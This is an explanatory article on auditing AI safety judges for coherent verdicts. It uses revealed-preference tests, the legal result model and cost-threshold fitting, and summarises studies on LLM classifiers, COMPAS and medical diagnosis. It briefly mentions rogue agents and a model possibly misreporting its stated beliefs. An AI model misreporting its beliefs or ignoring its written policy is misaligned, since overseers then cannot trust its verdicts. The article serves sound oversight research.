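Andrews points out that the CCEI can equal 1 even though GARP fails, when one bundle costs exactly the full budget at the prices under which another was chosen. Such coincidences are likely in simple tests that use round numbers. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids them, provided the judge always spends its whole budget.

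Published GARP tests of language models have mostly involved ordinary economic decisions. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and a limited number of budgets. With two goods, any violation of GARP includes a direct clash between two choices, like the one above, so there is no need to search separately for longer loops. An audit of review time should offer at least three kinds of review, to also detect a judge whose choices are consistent two at a time but not as a whole.

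## Testing safe-or-unsafe verdicts against one another

Most safety judges read one answer and mark it safe or unsafe. The tests for choices from menus don't apply to these verdicts, because those tests link choices through the options that the menus share. A judge that passes one answer and flags another has not reversed itself, since the answers differ. To link the two verdicts, the auditor needs a way to say that one answer has a stronger case for being marked safe than the other.

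Courts have the same difficulty, because judges in common-law countries are supposed to follow earlier decisions, but no two cases share all their facts. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty set out a formal account of when an earlier decision settles a new case. In its simplest version, the result model, a new case must get the same verdict as an earlier one if its facts support that verdict at least as strongly. This requirement is called a fortiori consistency, from the Latin for "with stronger reason".

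### Factors and the ranking behind each verdict

In this model, a case is a set of factors, and a factor is a relevant fact that always counts toward the same verdict. For the medicine judge, two factors count toward unsafe (an over-limit dose and a user under 18) and two count toward safe (a warning and a nurse).

Each verdict implies a ranking of two sets of factors. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) explains that a decision in the result model shows only that all the factors for the outcome, taken together, outweigh all the factors against it. A related version, the reason model, also uses the reasons the judge cites. If one set outweighs another, it still does after the winning side gains a factor or the losing side loses one.

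Suppose an ordinary adult asks about a painkiller, and the chatbot's answer gives a dose above the limit along with a warning. The judge marks it safe, so {warning} outweighs {over-limit dose}. A nurse then asks the same question and gets an identical answer, but the judge marks it unsafe, so {over-limit dose} outweighs {warning, nurse}. This contradicts the first verdict, which implies that {warning, nurse} outweighs {over-limit dose}, because being a nurse can only count toward safe. No policy consistent with the stated directions yields both verdicts.

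For the general definition, take a verdict and write *F*(X) for the factors in case X that favor it and *A*(X) for the factors against it. Case Y is at least as strong as X for that verdict when

*F*(X) ⊆ *F*(Y) and *A*(Y) ⊆ *A*(X).

Two verdicts contradict each other if case X receives one verdict and case Y receives the opposite, even though Y is at least as strong a case as X for the verdict X received. A set of verdicts is consistent if no two of them contradict each other.

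The two cases may differ in several factors at once. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example of two lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. In both, the product could be reverse-engineered and the plaintiff had taken security measures. The first plaintiff had told outsiders the secret but won. The second had told nobody, and the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, but the defendant won. The decisions contradict each other because the second plaintiff had more in their favor and less against them.

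Other pairs have no order. An over-limit dose with a warning and a normal dose without one are each safer than the other in one respect, so the judge may pass either, both or neither without being inconsistent. The medicine judge's twelve kinds of case form 66 pairs, of which 42 have an order and 24 do not.

### From consistent verdicts to a complete policy

Checking pairs is enough to test safe-or-unsafe verdicts for consistency, though it can miss a cycle of preferences. Liu and colleagues show why by treating a judge as a classifier, a function that assigns an outcome to every possible combination of factors. They call a classifier two-way monotonic if, whenever it gives a case either outcome, it gives the same outcome to every case that has at least the same factors for that outcome and no new factors against it. They prove that a set of decisions is consistent if and only if some two-way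 monotonic classifier reproduces all of them.

This is a representation theorem of the kind that Afriat proved for budgets. Their classifiers may leave some cases undetermined, but an auditor can always build a policy that decides every case. The policy marks a combination unsafe if it is at least as strong for "unsafe" as one the judge flagged, and marks all others safe. It respects the directions and reproduces every flag. It would disagree with a "safe" verdict only if the judge had passed a case at least as strong for "unsafe" as one it flagged, which would be a contradictory pair.

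The policy built this way is the most lenient one that fits the judge's verdicts. Starting from the passed cases and flagging everything else gives the strictest. Where the two policies differ on a case, the verdicts so far are consistent with either passing or flagging it.

*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) shows that if one past decision requires a new case to go one way and another requires it to go the opposite way, the two decisions already contradict each other. An auditor can therefore check for conflicts using only the verdicts the judge has given, without inventing new cases that might expose them.

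### Building matched cases

The auditor starts by listing the factors and fixing their directions from the written policy. Fitting the directions to data is risky, as a study of COMPAS shows. COMPAS is a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale and recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the recommendations were consistent with the program's own risk scores. All of the recommendations were consistent when the researchers set the directions by hand, so that a higher risk never meant less supervision, but only 22% were consistent when the directions came from a linear regression.

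Next the auditor takes a real answer and writes versions of it that differ by one factor at a time. Turning the user into a nurse takes an edit to one clause of the question, with the answer left alone, and adding a warning takes one new sentence. The twelve kinds of case give 20 pairs that differ by a single factor. If the judge has seen all twelve versions, checking those pairs is enough to find any inconsistency, because a series of one-factor steps, each strengthening the case for "safe", connects any two cases that can be ranked. If the verdict goes from safe to unsafe over that series, it must switch the wrong way at one of the steps.

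Using matched versions also protects against factors missing from the list, because those factors are the same in both versions. Without matching, a coherent system can look highly inconsistent if the auditor lacks some of the information it uses. When van Woerkom and colleagues tested the COMPAS risk scores against the personal details and criminal records that the news outlet ProPublica had collected, only 0% to 14% of the scores were consistent. Yet COMPAS's developers describe the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum cannot break a fortiori consistency when each weight's sign matches the stated direction. The researchers concluded that missing data was the most likely explanation, since COMPAS also uses information, such as education and past noncompliance, that ProPublica never received.

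For this reason the auditor should first compare versions of the same answer. Comparing verdicts across different answers tests the much stronger hypothesis that nothing outside the list matters.

Each version also needs a fresh session. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models guarding information tended to follow their own earlier decision when a similar item came up later in the same conversation. If a judge did this, its verdicts could agree within one session even if they would have contradicted each other in separate sessions.

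### Counting contradictions and removing them

Suppose the judge gives these verdicts on six versions of an answer with an over-limit dose:

| User | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Ordinary adult | unsafe | safe |
| Nurse | safe | unsafe |

Two pairs of verdicts are contradictory. The judge passed the answer with a warning for an ordinary adult but flagged it for a nurse, and it passed the answer without a warning for a nurse but flagged it when the warning was included. Seven pairs in the table differ by one factor, so the contradiction rate is two in seven. The auditor should report the rate for each factor separately, because a judge that mishandles warnings needs a different fix from one that mishandles occupations.

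Both contradictions involve the verdict on the nurse's answer with a warning. Dropping it leaves five consistent verdicts out of six, or 83%. This percentage is the counterpart of the Houtman-Maks index, which is used for choices from menus, but it is easier to compute. Every contradictory pair links a "safe" verdict to an "unsafe" one, so the graph of contradictions is bipartite. By Kőnig's theorem, the smallest number of verdicts that must be dropped to remove every contradiction therefore equals the largest number of contradictory pairs that can be chosen with no two sharing a verdict. Standard matching algorithms find that number quickly, even for thousands of verdicts.

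van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, use a different measure, the share of cases that no other case contradicts. In the table only three of the six verdicts are free of contradiction, so this measure gives 50% where the other gives 83%.

The gap can be far larger in real data. Van Woerkom and colleagues examined 5,873 records of whether defendants reoffended within two years and found that only 8% were consistent. They traced this to a small number of outliers. One was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offenses who reoffended, and her record alone contradicted those of 2,296 people who did not. The records show what defendants did rather than what a judge decided, so there is no reason to expect them to follow a policy. When the researchers kept only age and number of earlier offenses, and replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a short,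 sensible rule, consistency rose to 100%. An auditor who reports only the share of uncontradicted verdicts could therefore make a judge with a few odd verdicts look thoroughly incoherent.

### The nearest test on a language model

No published work appears to apply the result model to the verdicts of a safety or moderation judge. Even in law, researchers have seldom evaluated it on data, according to Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*. Di Florio and colleagues want to use such models to check machine-learning classifiers, but their work so far is theoretical.

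In the closest experiment, described in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. For each suspect, they made five versions with a worse record and five with a better one by changing the charge or the number of earlier offenses, while keeping age and sex the same. They then checked whether the model treated any suspect more leniently when the record was worse. This is the matched-case design, though they did not present it as a test of the result model.

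At temperature zero they found violations for 78 suspects (5%). Most of these involved the answer "undecided". The verdict flipped between yes and no in the wrong direction in only ten cases. At temperature 0.5 they found 21 violations, including two flips. Since each suspect had ten altered versions, the rate per comparison must be lower than the rate per suspect.

Safety judges probably won't do as well. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the records having only a few fields, which let the model apply a simple rule. They also asked the same model to forecast quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. Its forecasts badly violated that order on 42% of the questions, and GPT-4's did on 16%. A chatbot's answer about medicine is free text and contains much more that could distract a safety judge than a bail record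 does. However, both models are now very old, and newer ones may do better.

The "undecided" answers matter in practice because many moderation systems have a middle verdict, such as "send to a human". The auditor must decide beforehand whether this verdict ranks between safe and unsafe. If it does, the auditor can use the version of the model that van Woerkom and colleagues used for COMPAS, which also handles longer severity scales. In that version, past cases limit the grade a new case can receive. In their example, a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offense has a risk score of 5 and a 20-year-old man with four has a score of 8, so a 25-year-old woman with two must score between 5 and 8.

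### When the list of factors is at fault

The result model assumes that a factor always favors the same outcome, whatever else is true of the case. That assumption can be wrong. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but the two together may be a reason to go.

This objection applies to the medicine judge's contradictory pair. Perhaps being a nurse counts toward safe except when the dose is over the limit, where a nurse's ability to act on the answer immediately matters more. Both verdicts could then come from one sensible policy. An auditor who finds this plausible can drop the assumption that being a nurse counts toward safe, and compare nurses' cases only with each other. The test would still be demanding, with 120 of the 4,096 possible patterns of verdicts passing instead of 50, but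 it would no longer catch the pair.

The pattern of failures helps distinguish an interaction from incoherence. If the judge is stricter with nurses on nearly every over-limit dose and on no others, it probably has a rule the auditor did not anticipate. If it is stricter with nurses on some over-limit doses and more lenient on others, an interaction between being a nurse and exceeding the limit does not explain the failures. An auditor who revises a direction after seeing the verdicts should test the new one on fresh cases, because it was chosen to fit the old ones.

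People may also disagree from the start about which way a factor should change the verdict. Earlier studies with the same kind of records had asked whether a suspect would commit another crime. Fluri and colleagues asked instead whether the suspect should get bail, because beyond some point one more offense could conceivably make reoffending less probable, though this is unlikely. It is much harder to defend granting bail because a suspect committed more crimes. A safety auditor can likewise rely most on factors whose effect nobody would seriously dispute, such as a doubled dose.

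Yes-or-no factors can be too coarse. Morello and colleagues studied 201 US court decisions on whether police had enough suspicion of drug crime to prolong a traffic stop. In some cases the court found enough suspicion when the only factor was "vehicle contents suggest drugs", while in others it did not, even with further grounds for suspicion. But that factor could cover a strong smell of marijuana or syringes, and the stronger signs tended to appear where the courts found suspicion. Grading the factor by strength would probably remove some of the contradictions. Coarser factors also reduced consistency in COMPAS. When van Woerkom and colleagues replaced the ten-point risk scores with low, medium and high, the consistency of the supervision levels fell from 100% to 72%. For the medicine judge, "has a warning" might cover both "never take more than this in a day" and "results may vary", so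 the auditor should use identical wording in every version or grade the warnings.

The last difficulty is recording the factors correctly. An auditor working with thousands of real answers will probably use another model to extract them, and that model's errors become part of the test. Suppose it records each of the four facts correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will then get all eight facts in a pair right only 66% of the time. A single misread case can also create many false contradictions, just as the 49-year-old woman's record created real ones. Fluri and colleagues avoided the problem by editing fields in a fixed template, so they knew exactly what had changed. An auditor can come close to this by editing matched versions of chatbot answers by hand. If a model writes the versions, someone should check that changing the user to a nurse didn't also make the answer more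 technical.

Contradictions can also expose errors in the data. The COMPAS supervision levels were 100% consistent with the ten-point risk scores but only 84% consistent with the raw scores behind them. This discrepancy led van Woerkom and colleagues to find a fault in how the dataset's raw scores were converted to ten-point scores, which seems to have gone unnoticed through years of scrutiny. An auditor should therefore review the most contradicted cases by hand before concluding that the judge is at fault.

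## Testing whether verdicts fit one trade-off between missed harms and false alarms

The factor test cannot rank some pairs of answers, such as an over-limit dose with a warning and a normal dose without one. If the judge also states the probability that each answer will cause harm, the auditor can rank the answers by that probability. A judge with one policy should then flag answers above some threshold and pass those below it. The threshold shows how the judge weighs a missed harm against a false alarm.

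### The flagging threshold

Suppose the medicine judge believes that an answer will cause harm with probability *p*. Let *m* be the cost of missing a harm and *f* the cost of a false alarm. If the judge passes the answer, its expected cost is *p* × *m*. If it flags the answer, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *f*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *f*, which is the same as *p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*).

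If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should flag answers whose probability of harm is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and about 0.09 if a miss is ten times as bad. Only this ratio matters, so the auditor doesn't need to measure either error in money or any other unit.

The auditor can also infer the trade-off from the verdicts. A threshold of *t* means that a miss counts as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. If the judge passes answers it rates at a 5%, 10% and 15% chance of harm, and flags those it rates at 25% and 40%, its threshold lies between 15% and 25%. A miss must then count as between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

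Some judges can also send an answer to a human for review. If each review counts as a loss of *d*, the judge should pass answers whose probability of harm is below *d*/*m*, flag those above 1 − *d*/*f*, and send the rest for review. With *m* = 4, *f* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, it would send answers between 12.5% and 50% for review.

The rule assumes that all missed harms are equally bad. A sensible judge would use a lower threshold for answers that risk liver failure than for answers that risk a mild rash. The auditor should therefore group cases by severity and expect one ratio within each group.

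### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal the costs

When the medicine judge flags an answer, it may believe that harm is 60% likely and treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Or it may believe that harm is only 15% likely but treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, which puts its threshold for flagging at 10%.

A larger set of verdicts does not help, because any cost ratio can fit all of them. The auditor only has to suppose that the judge gave every flagged answer a probability of harm above the threshold and every passed answer one below it.

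Error counts can also give a misleading picture of how a judge weighs missed harms against false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of models that process audio, compares an AI judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge made 43 false alarms and missed only three unsafe responses, a ratio that might suggest it treats a miss as about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. But in all 43 false alarms, the model had refused a dangerous request and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. The paper attributes these errors to the judge's reliance on the topic. If that is right, the judge was overestimating the danger, and the ratio is little evidence of how much worse it considers a miss.

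To learn about the costs, the auditor needs either the true labels or the judge's own probabilities.

### What the auditor can test with true labels

*A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) derives a test of whether a chooser with imperfect information updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and then maximizes expected utility. The test makes no assumption about what the chooser noticed. Such a chooser can never raise its expected utility by replacing every instance of one action with another.

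For a safe-or-unsafe judge, this rules out two improvements. Passing everything that the judge flagged must not lower the total cost, and neither must flagging everything that it passed. The first condition requires (false alarms × *f*) ≤ (hits × *m*), where a hit is a harmful answer that the judge flagged. The second requires (misses × *m*) ≤ (correct passes × *f*). Together they give

false alarms / hits ≤ *m*/*f* ≤ correct passes / misses.

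Some trade-off between missed harms and false alarms satisfies both conditions whenever the judge flags at least as large a share of the harmful answers as of the harmless ones. So on a single batch of cases, any judge no worse than chance will pass, including one that flags everything. Caplin and Martin's 2011 draft of the paper excludes choosers who always take the same action, because a utility function that makes that action the best is trivial to find.

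The test becomes useful when the auditor splits the cases into groups that the judge can tell apart. For example, pharmacists might label 100 answers about painkillers and 100 about sleeping pills, where the harms are similarly severe.

| Topic | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct passes | Possible *m*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 15 | 30 | 5 | 50 | 2 to 10 |
| Sleeping pills | 25 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
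| Both | 40 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 1 to 3 |

The judge passes on each topic separately and when the auditor pools them. But no ratio lies in both of the first two ranges, so the judge does not appear to apply the same trade-off to both topics, although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The auditor found this without asking the judge for any probabilities.

An accurate judge's error rates fit a wide range of trade-offs between missed harms and false alarms. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue AI agents, reports that its AI judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the others, in a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue. Those rates are consistent with treating a missed rogue case as anywhere from 0.67 to 233 times as bad as a false alarm. The study's StaticGuard, a detector that matches fixed patterns, caught 86% of rogue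 cases but raised false alarms on 78% of the others, which fits only ratios from about 10 to 18. An auditor infers a judge's trade-off from its mistakes, so the test needs many cases difficult enough to produce them.

A further assumption, from signal detection theory, can narrow the range. The theory, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* applies to refusals, treats a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones as separate from its readiness to refuse. The standard form assumes that the model's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for safe items and one for unsafe items. Under that assumption, the figures for *StepShield*'s judge imply a ratio of about 13, but the published rates do not show that the assumption holds.

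Caplin and Martin's test also assumes that the chooser knows how common each outcome is. If only 1% of cases were rogue and *StepShield*'s judge kept the same error rates, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.67 to 5.8. Many benchmarks have a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic, so a judge that behaves as if it were in deployment can seem to weigh missed harms against false alarms oddly on a benchmark.

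### How Yamin and colleagues estimated implied costs

When true labels are scarce, the auditor can ask the judge for probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* No one seems to have published the same kind of estimate for a safety judge.

They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, and treated GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and GPT-5 with high reasoning as separate models. The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. For each patient, they first asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate session, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could make a decision, and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. If the model said it could not decide,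 they counted that as deferring. The model could therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, with a separate penalty for a false positive, a missed illness and a deferral.

Few real choosers apply a threshold perfectly, so Yamin and colleagues used a logit model, the most common form of random utility model. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to minus its expected cost. For a judge that can only flag or pass, the probability of flagging is

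σ(*p* × *m* − (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that reward models use. With *m* = 8 and *f* = 2, the judge flags half the time at its threshold of 0.2, 73% of the time when *p* is 0.3, and 95% when *p* is 0.5. Multiplying both costs by ten would leave the threshold at 0.2 but make the judge flag almost every answer at 0.3. The ratio of the costs therefore describes the trade-off, while their size describes how consistently the judge applies it.

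A program then finds the penalties that make the observed decisions most probable. Yamin and colleagues measure coherence by how often the model took the action with the lowest expected penalty, given its stated probability and the fitted penalties.

### What they found

The table shows this match rate, averaged over the four medical tasks. The first two columns use costs the model reported, either for the condition in general or for the particular patient. The other columns use fitted costs.

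| Model | Reported, general | Reported, per patient | Basic prompt | Own probability added | Reference probability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

With the basic prompt, a single set of costs fitted to each task explained 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, while their self-reported costs explained only 24% to 60%. The self-reported costs overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false positive, relative to the fitted costs.

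Part of that gap comes from the method, because the program chooses the fitted costs to match the decisions. The prompt also asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the model used, so a model could recommend one weighting and apply another without misdescribing itself. The results still show that an auditor cannot use a model's recommended costs in place of costs estimated from its decisions.

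When the researchers put a probability into the decision prompt, the match rose to between 85% and 100%. The probability was either the model's own estimate from the earlier session or a reference figure, taken from patient records for heart disease and diabetes and from clinician-specified probability models for fever and colic. But adding it also changed the trade-off implied by the verdicts. The models deferred less often, as if deferring now carried a higher penalty. An auditor who adds probabilities to a judge's prompt to make its verdicts easier to explain may therefore measure a different trade-off from the one the deployed judge makes.

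Yamin and colleagues also tried to steer the models by stating the costs in the prompt. The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, but its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, they did so in 25% and tended to fall short. Llama tended to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move the wrong way. Such errors were more common for the ratio of missed illnesses to false positives than for the cost of deferring. That ratio matters most for a judge that labels content safe or unsafe.

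The fitted costs still helped predict the effects of steering. Predictions of how much each cost prompt would reduce losses correlated at 0.56 with the actual reductions when they assumed that the model fully adopted the stated costs. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the predictions used the costs the model had in fact adopted. So even a judge that follows instructions imperfectly may apply its own trade-off consistently enough to be predictable.

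The benefit of supplying accurate probabilities was harder to predict. Predictions that assumed unchanged costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit, but the correlation rose to 0.75 when the costs were allowed to change too.

### Newer and weaker models

Stronger models appear to apply thresholds more consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions gave a probability threshold, some gave the penalty for each type of error, and some offered an equivalent bet. They then estimated the threshold each model actually used. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models used different thresholds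 for equivalent questions, and often needed a higher probability before placing a bet.

Smaller and older models can fail badly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families 11 cost ratios in three phrasings. The decisions responded in opposite directions to the two costs and fell in the correct order in only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Many developers use small models as judges because small models are cheap, so an auditor should not assume that results for the strongest models apply to the judge being tested.

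### When a good fit means little

A judge that nearly always gives the same verdict is easy to fit. If the medicine judge passes 95% of answers, the rule "always pass" matches 95% of its verdicts without using any probabilities. A fitted cost ratio that matches 96% improves on that rule by only one percentage point.

This problem probably affects one of the highest figures in the study. On diabetes, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6% of cases and its self-reported costs in none. Yamin and colleagues note that several models almost always deferred under the basic prompt, and a deferral cost near zero explains this almost perfectly. If GPT-5 was one of those models, the 98.6% match shows that it was cautious, but not that it weighed the two errors consistently. When the researchers gave GPT-5 its own probabilities, the match fell to 72%.

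The deferral question makes this harder to interpret. In the basic prompt, the question was whether the model *could* make a decision, with no mention of any consequence of saying no. A model might answer "no" because a short description is not enough for a diagnosis, without weighing the downsides of further tests.

An auditor should report the share of verdicts that the fitted trade-off matches alongside the share of cases with the most common verdict. Another useful baseline comes from shuffling the judge's stated probabilities among the cases and refitting the trade-off. If the share of matched verdicts barely falls, the probabilities were not explaining the verdicts.

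### Whether the stated probability lies behind the verdict

The estimate also depends on the judge basing its verdict on the probability it states. An earlier paper on the same four tasks, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), derived two requirements for this. First, as the stated probability rises, the model must shift toward actions that are better when the condition is present. Second, among cases with the same stated probability, the model's decision must not help predict the true diagnosis. If it does, the model used information that it left out of its stated probability.

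Every combination of model and task violated the second condition, though often only slightly. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three models, though the margin of error included zero for two of those three. Only one of the 16 combinations clearly violated the first condition. A model that meets both conditions behaves just like a nearly rational chooser who holds the stated belief, but it could still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

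Random error in the probabilities seems to be a smaller problem than systematic error. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the median implied ratios changed by at most 2.5%. But a judge that systematically understates risk would appear to have a lower threshold than it really does.

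Asking for the probability and the verdict in one prompt can distort the probability. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for the probability that a software patch would fail, along with a decision to accept or reject it. Changing only the stated costs and the resulting threshold should have left the probabilities the same, but they moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of that was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the shift was clearly larger than such variation could explain. When the prompt included the exact threshold, Mistral's model gave that number as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of the matched cases without the threshold.

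Three of the four reviewers nevertheless made decisions that matched their own stated probabilities on 88% to 98% of calls. But when accepting a bad patch was penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, all four did worse than if they had rejected every patch. A high match rate from a single prompt is therefore not enough to show coherence, because the model may have adjusted its probability to suit its decision or copied a number from the prompt.

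Some evidence favors stated probabilities. For the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability captured more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about taking on contracts were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success. An auditor should still check the judge being tested, since weak models' stated probabilities were much less informative.

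### Running the test on a safety judge

The auditor first defines the event whose probability the judge will state, which must be the event the verdict concerns. If the written policy prohibits answers that could lead someone to take a harmful dose, the auditor should ask for the probability that the answer meets that description. The probability that a particular user will come to harm is different and usually much smaller.

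The cases should include many answers that the judge is uncertain about. Suppose it passes every answer it rates as at most 2% likely to be harmful, flags every answer it rates as at least 95% likely, and is given none in between. Its verdicts then fit any policy that weighs a missed harm between about 0.05 and 49 times as heavily as a false alarm. The auditor can produce harder cases by varying the dose or weakening the warning in matched versions of an answer.

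Each case then needs two kinds of session. In the first kind, the judge sees the answer and gives a probability, with no mention of costs, thresholds or verdicts. The auditor repeats this about five times and averages the probabilities. In the second kind, the judge gives its verdict under the exact prompt used in deployment. The role and the written policy should stay the same throughout, since a strict policy and a lenient one can justify different thresholds.

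Next, the auditor plots the share of answers flagged against the stated probability. If the share does not rise with the probability, no trade-off of this kind explains the verdicts. If it does, the auditor uses half the cases to fit the weights given to missed harms and false alarms, then measures how well those weights and the two baselines predict the verdicts on the other half.

The main test is whether one ratio fits the verdicts across groups that should share it. For the medicine judge, the groups might be painkillers and sleeping pills, or English and Hindi conversations, with severity held constant. The auditor fits one ratio to all the groups together, then a separate ratio to each. If the separate ratios predict new verdicts clearly better, the judge is not applying a single trade-off. The ratios could also differ because the judge states probabilities differently in Hindi, so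 the auditor should compare the stated probabilities with true labels in each group where labels exist.

If the written policy specifies the costs, the auditor can also change them and see how the judge's answers change. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors that this can reveal. The stated probability may shift when it should stay the same, or the verdict may not follow from the probability stated with it. Because repeated answers vary anyway, the paper calculates how large a shift chance alone would produce. If each stated probability varies with a standard deviation of ten points, a new answer will differ from the average of five earlier ones by nearly nine points on average, even if the costs have no effect.

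If a judge fails, its developer can ask it only for a probability and apply the threshold in code, so that the judge no longer makes the trade-off. When Kudum and colleagues applied the ten-to-one threshold in code to probabilities from an equal-cost prompt, losses fell for all four reviewers, though mainly because the rule then rejected almost every patch. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, similarly found that image classifiers did better, even by the cost-weighted measure, when the costs were applied to their predictions after training than when the costs were used in training.

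The developer must also check that the judge's scores are probabilities. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) shows that a classifier trained to treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm should give a score of 0.9 to a case with a 50% chance of being positive. Applying a threshold that also reflects how bad each error is would count that difference twice.

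## Separating the policy from its wording

A judge can pass every test described so far without following its written policy, because those tests keep the policy fixed. A medicine judge that ignored its prompt and flagged every answer that names a dose would be coherent. To find out whether the written policy controls the verdicts, the auditor has to change the policy and keep the answers the same.

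Rewording the policy should not change any verdicts, while changing what it prohibits should change the verdicts on the affected answers and no others. An audit needs to test both, because a judge that ignores its prompt gets a perfect score on rewording. A judge that becomes stricter whenever the prompt changes will respond to a stricter policy, but also to a paraphrase.

### Rewriting a policy without changing it

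Weng and colleagues tested safety judges both ways. They started from a policy that prohibits six kinds of action, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing a user's data without authorization. The judges applied it to records of AI agents' actions from two public benchmarks, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the others judged subsets of 200 or 300.

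The researchers also set a third requirement, that any remaining instability should fall mainly on cases that people find ambiguous.

A model that was not among the judges rewrote the policy. Three kinds of rewrite were meant to preserve its meaning. They restructured sentences, substituted synonyms, or moved exceptions from the middle of a rule to the front. Two other kinds shifted the emphasis slightly, for example from "must not" to "should avoid".

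Three people then compared the rewrites with the original on six points: how strong each obligation was, what it covered, which exceptions applied, who had to justify an action, what to do when in doubt, and how serious a risk had to be. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that it matched the original on all six points. About 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

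This check is demanding, but it doesn't guarantee identical meaning. In the published example of synonym substitution, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent". A home address can be private without being confidential, and a company can authorize a disclosure that its customer never consented to. So a different verdict could be correct on some records. Synonym substitution had the smallest effect of the three equivalent rewrites for every judge, so these differences in meaning probably don't explain the main results.

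### Excess flips

Because some verdicts change even on identical reruns, Weng and colleagues calculate an excess flip rate:

excess flips = (share of verdicts that change under the rewrite) − (share that change on an identical rerun).

For GPT-5.4-mini, each kind of equivalent rewrite changed roughly 6% to 10% of verdicts, but reruns alone changed 6.8%. The excess over reruns was only 1.1%. The table gives results for all five judges.

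| Judge | Rerun flips | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

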